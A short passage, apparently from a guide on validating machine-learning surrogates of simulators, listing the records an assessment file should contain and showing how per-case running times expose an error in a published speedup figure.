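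Another assessor should be able to reach the same decision, or see exactly why not, without asking the developers. The file should contain:

- the context of use, the error budget and the date when someone fixed each threshold
- identifiers for the surrogate's weights, the simulator, the training data and the software
- the cases in each split, and how many versions the developers tried
- the inputs, surrogate output and simulator output for every test case, including failed runs
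- the monitor's flags, the fallback used each time, the spot checks and any occasion when a person overruled the surrogate
- the role granted, who granted it, and which changes will reopen the decision

Results for individual cases matter because readers can use them to find errors in summary figures. Ben Braiek and colleagues' results table gives a speedup of 14 for runway length, but the running times beside it, just under three hours and 1 minute 54 seconds, imply 94, which also fits the average speedup in their paper.
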